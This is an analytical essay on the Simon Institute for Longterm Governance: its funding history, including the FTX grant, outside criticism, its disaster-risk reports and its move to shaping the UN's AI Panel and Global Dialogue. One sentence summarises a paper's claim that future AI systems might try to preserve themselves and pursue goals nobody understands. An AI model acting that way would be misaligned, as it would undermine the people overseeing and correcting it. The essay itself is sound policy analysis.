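Applying as an organisation also made funders more cautious, although being one had given Stauffer and Snoeij access to diplomats. When the EA Meta Fund backed the two in 2019, it had to judge only them and a research plan, and its commitment ended when the money ran out. In 2021, funders had to consider a board of six, a group of advisers, staff yet to be hired, and supporters inside governments and the UN whom the founders could not name in public. The funders did not have the capacity to vet everyone. An organisation can also find other donors and outlast its founders, which presumably explains the worry about shutting the institute down.

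The EA Infrastructure Fund, one of the EA Funds, compromised by agreeing to pay for a minimal version of the institute and evaluate it properly after March 2022. The institute agreed not to pursue any other grant above CHF 100,000 until then. This limit makes sense for a trial, because a large grant from elsewhere would have let the institute expand before the evaluation. But the first year's income is a poor measure of how much support was available, because of this limit and because the founders put fundraising aside from September 2021 to concentrate on their work.

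The institute also raised smaller sums from other sources. The Swiss government signed an agreement to provide CHF 50,000 for a project on existential risk governance, and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface arranged CHF 30,000 for the tabletop exercise. Private donors gave about CHF 68,000. Together with the money from EA Funds, these amounts exceed the CHF 144,000 the institute said it had received, probably because some of the agreed money had not yet arrived.

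The founders argued that the shortage of money was a risk because they had nobody to spare if a crisis arose. That is fair, although a very small institute is also less likely to cause a crisis. They thought they were unlikely to be doing harm, and reported that longtermists with experience of international policy did not find the work particularly risky. They said the people who worried more tended to know the UN less well. That may be true, but a year with so few large events did not test the founders' caution much.

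They also accepted some blame for being hard to judge. They had not posted on the Effective Altruism Forum since the launch, so the people best placed to fund them could see almost none of their work.

### Nuño Sempere's criticism

The most thorough public criticism came from Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, in comments under the Simon Institute's review. He first asked whether the founders wanted an "overly negative and perhaps inaccurate comment", and they happily said yes. But he also thought the work with the UN and the Swiss government could be very exciting, depending on the details, and that a grant would make sense for a funder willing to accept many failures for a few big successes.

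His biggest doubt was about the UN itself, which he expected to be mediocre and not very relevant, partly because the US often prefers to act outside it. He pointed out that New START, a nuclear arms treaty, had not come out of a UN framework, and that the Biological Weapons Convention had a tiny budget. He also questioned the institute's premise that no country could secure humanity's future alone. He suggested that it might be good enough for AI policy if the US, China and perhaps Britain avoided an AI arms race.

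New START, an agreement between the United States and Russia, shows that great powers can bypass the UN when they only need each other. It is weaker evidence about pandemics, which can start anywhere. The convention's budget is a more awkward example, because the institute's most successful event took place around one of the convention's meetings. A neglected body may be easier to help, but governments may also neglect it because they do not intend to use it. The founders did not try to settle this in the review and planned to make the case for the UN in a separate post.

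Sempere was also unsure how much the institute had added to projects it shared with others. He asked about its counterfactual value, meaning what would not have happened without it, and its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of each participant's share of the credit for a joint result. A participant's Shapley value is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could have joined.

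Suppose, for example, that the dinner really was worth $50,000 and could not have happened without both the institute and the Oxford group. Each then has a counterfactual value of $50,000, and if both claim that amount, they claim twice what the dinner was worth. The institute's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two possible orders of joining. If it joins first, it adds nothing, because there is no dinner yet. If it joins second, it adds the full $50,000. The average is $25,000, still more than three times the cost. With *n* equally indispensable participants, the institute's share would be $50,000/*n*, which covers the cost if there are no more than seven participants.

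Sharing the credit would therefore not make the dinner a bad use of money if the grantmaker's price was about right. The workshop with CSER is harder to judge because CSER was already trying to connect researchers on catastrophic risk with policymakers and might have run a similar workshop anyway. The institute also gave no estimate of what its own part was worth.

Sempere's other main complaint was about the writing. The opening sections struck him as "fake-ish", and he could not tell what the institute meant by having "mandates" from UN bodies or how its staff spent most of their time. He guessed that they were building relationships with busy, fairly altruistic bureaucrats, perhaps hoping eventually to help create a treaty or an international agency, and wondered why they had not just written that. He also wanted a rough estimate of how much the institute could improve the UN's plans with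 the $4 million or so it was asking for. This was a reasonable request, because the sum was more than 25 times the first year's income and readers had to rely almost entirely on the founders' judgement of what it would buy.

Seifert eventually thanked Sempere for "the very reasonable critiques". He wrote that he had meant to reply in depth, but that it was "continuously not the best use of time". The institute now had about two years of funding. He directed Sempere to its blog, while conceding that it was written for a UN audience and might leave him undecided. The reply was polite and candid but answered none of the questions. At the launch, Stauffer and Seifert had hoped for scrutiny and said they would engage with it. With so few staff, they had to limit the time they spent on this, and once they had funding, convincing other effective altruists was less urgent.

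Sempere later expressed some regret about his comment. He still didn't think he had been exactly wrong, but he felt he had shown too little respect for how hard it is to run an organisation and had set a bar that was "in some sense inhuman". He would now give such feedback in private. That would have been kinder to the founders, but donors would have lost one of the few detailed outside assessments of the institute.

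### The FTX grant and the board's decision

The institute's finances changed within months of the review. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on the institute, as of July 2022 it had received $820,000 from the FTX Future Fund and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had rejected it earlier. However, the page's edit history shows that the second figure came from an announcement of recommended grants, so some of that money may not have arrived yet.

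The two grants came to almost twice the $650,000 the founders needed to work full-time for two years, but less than a third of the $4.3 million they wanted for a team. The Future Fund's grant alone was nearly 18 times what EA Funds had given in the first year. The founders now had a record to show, but they had also found a much less cautious donor. The American Bankruptcy Institute notes that the Future Fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and that most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A fund trying to spend that much so quickly can back organisations it has doubts about, so its grant is weak evidence that the Simon Institute had answered the earlier concerns.

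FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned the same day and said the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments. It is unclear how much of the $820,000 the institute had received by then, and no record of a repayment or settlement has been found.

Other recipients did return their money. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, set its grant aside and by 2024 had given it back, minus legal and administrative costs, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX*. It had other supporters and had spent little of the money, and it thought the moral question was more complex for organisations without those advantages. CarbonPlan (2024), a small nonprofit that had used its donation largely for research on carbon offsets, said the FTX estate's lawyers emailed it in December 2023 and it agreed to return $200,000. According to *FTX Examiner Report*, a post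 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. The institute's grant was four times the size of CarbonPlan's, so if the Future Fund had paid it in full, the lawyers probably contacted the institute too.

Without the FTX money, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant would have supported the two founders for about 14 months on their minimal budget. The institute later received larger and steadier funding from Open Philanthropy, whose *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* records a grant of $1,461,194 over two years as part of the foundation's work on risks from advanced AI.

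The governing board was due to decide in March 2023 whether the institute had succeeded. The institute carried on, so the board evidently did not close it, but no public record has come to light of that decision or of the fuller impact assessment that the founders had planned for late 2022. By then, two of the six board members had a closer interest in the outcome. Igor Linkov was leading the project that the Swiss government had agreed to fund, and Nicolas Seidler's Geneva Science-Policy Interface was a partner in the tabletop exercise. They may have judged the institute fairly, but outsiders cannot tell how strictly the board applied the five signs, or whether it applied them at all.

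## The move from catastrophic risk in general to AI at the United Nations

In April 2022, the Simon Institute planned to devote much of the next two years to *Our Common Agenda*, the 2021 report in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out how he wanted international cooperation to change. According to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, his proposals for dealing with major risks included a Global Risk Report every five years and an Emergency Platform for complex global crises. The institute counted 17 of his 69 proposals as directly relevant to longtermist goals. Governments were due to discuss the agenda at a Summit of the Future in September 2023.

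The institute said that the Secretary-General's office had asked it to contribute. It planned to brief his advisory board on effective multilateralism, supply research for the first risk report, look for governments that would support work on existential risk, and bring people such as Toby Ord to Geneva. After the summit, it would publish an evaluation and reconsider its plans.

The Simon Institute committed to working on existential risk until at least 2025, but did not promise to keep treating all such risks together. It said only that it "currently" worked on risk in general rather than on single threats such as engineered pathogens or AI. The general focus suited the way diplomats talked and kept the institute from being "branded as too partisan". Only the most ambitious of its three budgets, at CHF 8 million, included specialist teams for biosecurity and AI.

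The summit took place a year late, in September 2024. By then the institute had already narrowed its work to AI.

### Two reports on disaster risk

The institute's most substantial work on risk in general came out in 2023, through the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). The office's work centres on the Sendai Framework, an agreement on reducing disaster risk that governments adopted in 2015 and that runs until 2030. They met in May 2023 to review progress at the halfway point, as IISD's *Summary report, 17–19 May 2023* (2023) describes. (IISD, the International Institute for Sustainable Development, reports on UN negotiations.)

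For the review, the institute produced a 61-page study on biotechnology and AI, UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023). The study argued that the risks of new technologies had often been small compared with their benefits, but that this was no longer true because technology was changing too fast for risk governance to keep up. It also placed existential risk and technological hazards within the scope of the Sendai Framework, which was useful because it would let disaster officials take up AI under an agreement they already had.

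The second report, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), followed up the interest that UNDRR and the International Science Council had shown after the institute's workshop with CSER. Staff from UNDRR and the council wrote it with the institute, CSER and University College London. The institute paid for the report's literature review and survey.

The paper asked experts which of 302 catalogued hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe, commonly defined as one that could kill at least 10% of the world's population. COVID-19 killed about 0.1%. The paper used 254 responses and ranked hazards by the share of respondents who thought each could escalate, leaving out any hazard with fewer than five responses. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, for a score of 100%. Flash floods scored 49%, with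 38 respondents agreeing and 39 disagreeing. The top ten included pandemics, nuclear weapons and volcanic gases, but also harmful algal blooms and attacks on internet-connected devices.

This measures consensus much more than a hazard's likelihood or severity. A hazard would rank higher if all six people asked about it said yes than if 70 out of 77 did. That may help explain why algal blooms appeared alongside nuclear winter.

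AI was not in the catalogue of hazards, so it could not appear in the top ten and has no agreement score to compare with those of the other hazards. Some of the disaster experts surveyed pointed out that AI and climate change were missing, and Stauffer and colleagues gave each its own section. They described AI as a "transformative process" that could make many other hazards worse. It could help someone design a deadlier pathogen, push a diplomatic crisis towards war, or miss the start of an outbreak. They also called AI an existential risk in its own right, because future systems might improve themselves, try to preserve themselves and pursue goals that nobody understood. They based these claims on earlier research.

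The paper called for governments to prepare for what the worst hazards have in common, such as exponential growth and the ability to overwhelm emergency services, rather than deal with each hazard separately. The institute chose to focus on a single technology, AI, in the same year, which is slightly awkward. The two positions are compatible if AI makes pandemics and wars more likely, since work on AI would then reduce those risks too, but the institute did not give this explanation.

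### The narrowing in 2023

Digital Watch reports that the institute narrowed its focus in 2023, "recognising AI as one of the most consequential technologies of our time". This is the only stated reason that has come to light. It is a good reason to work on AI, but it does not explain why the institute gave up its work on pandemics, for which it already had a tabletop exercise and useful contacts, or why it no longer worried that working on a single cause would look partisan.

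The Simon Institute's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, a 2023 submission to the UN, partly shows how the institute's attention shifted. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* traces the Compact, an agreement on digital technology, to a proposal in *Our Common Agenda*. Within six months, the institute had held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" with diplomats, academics, companies, civil society and international officials. One conclusion was that the Compact should concentrate on AI governance. The institute then read what other organisations had submitted by the end of January 2023 and, to complement those submissions, wrote about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

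So the institute's UN contacts cared about AI governance, and the UN was about to negotiate on it. However, the workshops were about what the Compact should cover, and it would be a guess to say they made the whole institute change course.

The submission attributed a wide range of problems, from bias and surveillance to a possible loss of human control, to the same two causes. Developers of foundation models were not accountable enough, and nobody had good interpretability tools, which show how a model reaches its outputs. This argument was politically useful because a diplomat worried about discrimination and a researcher worried about runaway AI could support the same measures. A year earlier, officials had been asking the institute why they should care about unlikely disasters. But the argument oversimplifies the causes, since a government can spy on its citizens with a model it fully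 understands.

The institute made four recommendations:

- a UN programme to build expertise in AI, with scholarships for people from poorer countries;
- international coordination of the organisations that audit AI systems, on the model of a forum run by the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- shared reporting of AI incidents, with protection for whistleblowers;
- safety standards that can differ between countries but still work together.

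These are sensible and fairly cautious, and rely heavily on bodies and methods that already existed. The submission also shows signs of being written by newcomers to the field. It described Constitutional AI, in which the developer Anthropic trains a model using feedback based on written principles, as "a set of hard-coded rules", a mistake a specialist would probably not have made.

### From the Compact to the Panel

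By late April 2024, UN member states had the zero draft, the first full text of the Compact. According to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, the draft proposed several new mechanisms, including an international scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue on AI governance. The institute wrote a seven-page response, which SebastianSchmidt (2024) summarised for effective altruists in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*.

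The institute liked the draft's ambition, its precision and its effort to strengthen existing bodies rather than duplicate them, but it also found gaps. The draft treated AI as one technology, and the institute thought that separating narrow systems from advanced ones would let governments spread the benefits of narrow systems while being careful about advanced ones. It also wanted governments to agree on red lines, thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable, and to acknowledge what the Global South contributes to the AI supply chain. Finally, the draft did not say where or how governments would make decisions about AI. That last gap is the most serious, because assessing evidence in a panel or discussing it in a dialogue does not give either body the authority to stop a dangerous system.

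Governments adopted the Compact, which included the Panel and the Dialogue, in September 2024 and began negotiating the details in January 2025. This negotiation became the institute's priority. Its staff described their aims for the Panel on the Luma page for a San Francisco meetup, *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, as the United Nations' *FAQ* records.

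| What the institute wanted from the Panel | What the UN set up |
|---|---|
| Rapid consensus on new AI capabilities and risks | A panel of 40 experts whose first report came out within a year |
| Help for international discussion based on evidence | A yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the Panel's first report as a reference point |
| Support from both the United States and China | Adoption by consensus, so no country forced a vote |

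The fit is good on the first two aims. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to complete each assessment and its biodiversity panel takes three, though the long cycles leave time for thorough review. The fit with the third aim is harder to judge. A government can let a resolution pass without intending to use what the resolution creates, so consensus is weak evidence of American or Chinese support.

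The contentious issue was the Panel's independence. Developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and some role in guiding the Panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any influence. The members now serve in a personal capacity. This may have made the institute's first and third aims harder to combine, because governments are more likely to back a panel they can influence, but such a panel will be slower to agree on anything awkward.

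The institute probably did not originate the basic idea of the Panel or the Dialogue. Neither was among its four recommendations in 2023, and AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) traces both to the Compact and to the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The institute may have affected the details, but it was one of many groups offering views. Organisations could submit theirs during three weeks in February 2025, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) published a design from Oxford, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, on 2 May, the day of the draft's fourth reading.

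According to the event page, diplomats and international organisations respect the institute for its neutral facilitation of the Compact, but the page is publicity. The institute's collaborations are better evidence of its standing. UNDRR published with it, and Stauffer co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues), whose 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who later became co-chair of the Panel. The institute needs to be taken seriously to have influence, and because it works largely in private, that may be all outsiders can see. No independent account has come to light of a clause or decision that would have been different without the institute.

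### What the institute kept and what it gave up

Training produced little in the first year but is now a regular part of the institute's work. According to Digital Watch, the institute has given a three-part series of briefings on AI governance to diplomatic missions in Geneva, and courses in English and French to missions in New York. It has given diplomats live demonstrations of what AI systems can do, briefed them on subjects such as controlling the computing power that AI needs, and run workshops to support the negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue. This follows the lesson the founders drew from their tabletop exercise, to go where diplomats already were. The courses also had a more obvious use than the old training in decision-making, because diplomats about to negotiate a text on AI have an immediate reason to learn about it. There are no published figures for how many people attended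 or what they learned.

When the Simon Institute moved from catastrophic risk in general to AI, it stayed in Geneva, kept its focus on the UN and continued to connect researchers with diplomats, but it dropped three of the founders' early restraints.

The institute dropped its rule against policy recommendations first. In April 2022 it still said that it offered policy ideas only jointly with experts in the subject. In 2023 it made four recommendations under its own name in its submission on the Compact. It had consulted others before writing the submission, so the change was smaller than it looks, but by 2025 advising on the design of new institutions was among its main activities.

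The institute had also said in 2022 that it would not build up in-house research unless it received more than twice the roughly $4 million it was asking for and found a highly qualified person to lead the work. The known grants fall far short of that amount. The three largest total about $2.7 million, even if the FTX Future Fund paid in full. Yet the institute now describes its research on institutional design for AI as in-depth, and has written a report on the structure of the Panel and the Dialogue. It seems to have changed its mind, which is reasonable, since it is hard to advise on the design of a scientific panel without studying how such panels work.

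The decision to avoid single threats was always the most provisional of the three, and it ended with the narrowing in 2023.

The largest of those grants was a two-year grant made in 2024 by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It would pay for four or five people at about $160,000 per person per year, the rate in the founders' minimal budget from 2022. That is a proper team by the standards of 2021, but a small one for an institute active in both Geneva and New York. The grant would have ended in 2026, and no renewal is known.

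### The first Global Dialogue and the case for the UN

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and the Panel presented a preliminary report. According to IISD's summary, the report warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI and its capabilities. The event was close to ideal for the Simon Institute because it brought governments together in the institute's home city for a discussion based on a scientific assessment. The institute's role in the event is unclear, as are its current leadership and number of staff.

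Much of the case for the UN is that it can give governments a shared set of facts about AI. The UN says governments are making consequential decisions about AI using evidence that changes quickly, often conflicts and may not reflect local conditions. A country with few AI specialists has to rely on someone else's assessment, and may well prefer one by experts from every region to one from the companies or countries that build the models. A co-lead of the Dialogue's session on safe AI wrote in Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that separate efforts, such as a British-funded report on AI safety and a research agenda from Singapore, also needed to be brought together.

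Bengio went further in ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, a report by the UN's telecommunications agency. He said that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests were largely dictating the speed and direction of AI development, and called for a coordinated and democratic approach. He is surely right that most of the world has little say, but a forum does not give those countries power over the developers. In its 2023 submission, the institute observed that frontier AI came from a handful of large corporations that no single nation could easily regulate. This is a reason for states to act together, and the states where those corporations are based matter most. If those states prefer to deal with each other directly, as Sempere had expected in 2022, the Dialogue can inform them but can hardly bind them.

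Six months before the Dialogue, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against letting the event shrink to two days of scripted national statements. It recommended outcomes including a declaration on information integrity and guidelines for the use of AI in the public sector, and estimated that they would take the first two Dialogues to deliver. That pace is quick for the UN, but developers of frontier models release several generations in the same time.

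The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) argued that a purely technical UN process might water down its conclusions about risk, and wanted a separate body of independent scientists to assess advanced AI every year. The Panel's remit is broad, with findings in seven areas, but its first report was still blunt about safeguards. That counts against Carnegie's concern, although the report was preliminary, and a full report that governments have had time to fight over would be a harder test.

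The institute did not rely only on the UN. While it worked on the Panel in 2025, it was also exploring ways to mediate between the United States and China, which partly answers Sempere's objection. But a mediator has to look neutral to both sides, and the page for the institute's San Francisco meetup, after praising its neutrality, says that the West must "keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check", that export controls help, and that better diplomacy would serve the US government's objectives. This may have suited an American audience, but a Chinese diplomat who read it might well have doubted that the institute was neutral.
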